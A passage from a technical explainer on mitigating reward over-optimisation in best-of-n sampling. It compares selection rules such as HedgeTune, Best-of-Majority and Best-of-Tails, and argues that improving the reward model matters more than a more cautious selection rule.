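| Rule | Extra cost over best-of-n | Need for gold labels | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | None | To choose the temperature | Settles at a fixed level of selection |
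| HedgeTune | One calibration run | Essential | Keeps to the tuned setting |
| Penalty for atypical answers | A small network and extra passes per answer | To choose the penalty's weight | Fell 1.5 points on GSM8K by n = 512, against almost 8 without it |
| Ensemble of five | Five times the training and scoring | None for the mean or minimum | Less decline, but shared errors remain |
| Best-of-Majority | Matching the answers | To choose the threshold | Guarantee doesn't weaken |
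| Best-of-Tails | Almost none | To choose T and κ₀ | No decline in tests up to n = 1,024 |

The evidence in the last column is uneven. The guarantee for Best-of-Majority is a theorem, while the other entries for specific values of n come from a few base policies and mostly from weak reward models. No study has compared all six rules on the same pools of answers.

### A better reward model or a more cautious rule?

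A rule that uses only one reward model's scores can choose which score levels to draw from, but it can't distinguish between two answers with the same score. Its average gold reward therefore can't exceed that of the best score level. In the HedgeTune example, where gold reward peaks at the 96th percentile of proxy reward, this ceiling is 0.95. Best-of-15 already reaches 0.87, so any other rule that uses the same scores can add at most 0.08. A better reward model raises the ceiling. Typicality, agreement between samples and a second reward model with different errors could also raise it, because they add information.

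Using a stronger reward model helped more than using a more cautious selection rule. In the trial by Aminian and colleagues, the stronger reward model improved harmlessness by about 0.3, while smoothing the weaker one changed it by a few hundredths at most. In the GSM8K experiments by Huang and colleagues with Mistral-7B, replacing the weak OASST reward model with a stronger one helped far more than making the rule pessimistic. With the strongest reward model, the pessimistic rule gained less than best-of-n.

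A more cautious rule still makes sense when a better reward model is unavailable or too slow, or when a rare bad answer would do serious harm. A developer can choose between the remedies by collecting gold scores at several levels of proxy reward, including the highest. If quality is high at most of the upper levels and drops only among the highest scores, a smaller n or a softer rule will recover most of the lost quality. If quality barely rises with the score at any level, the reward model needs replacing.
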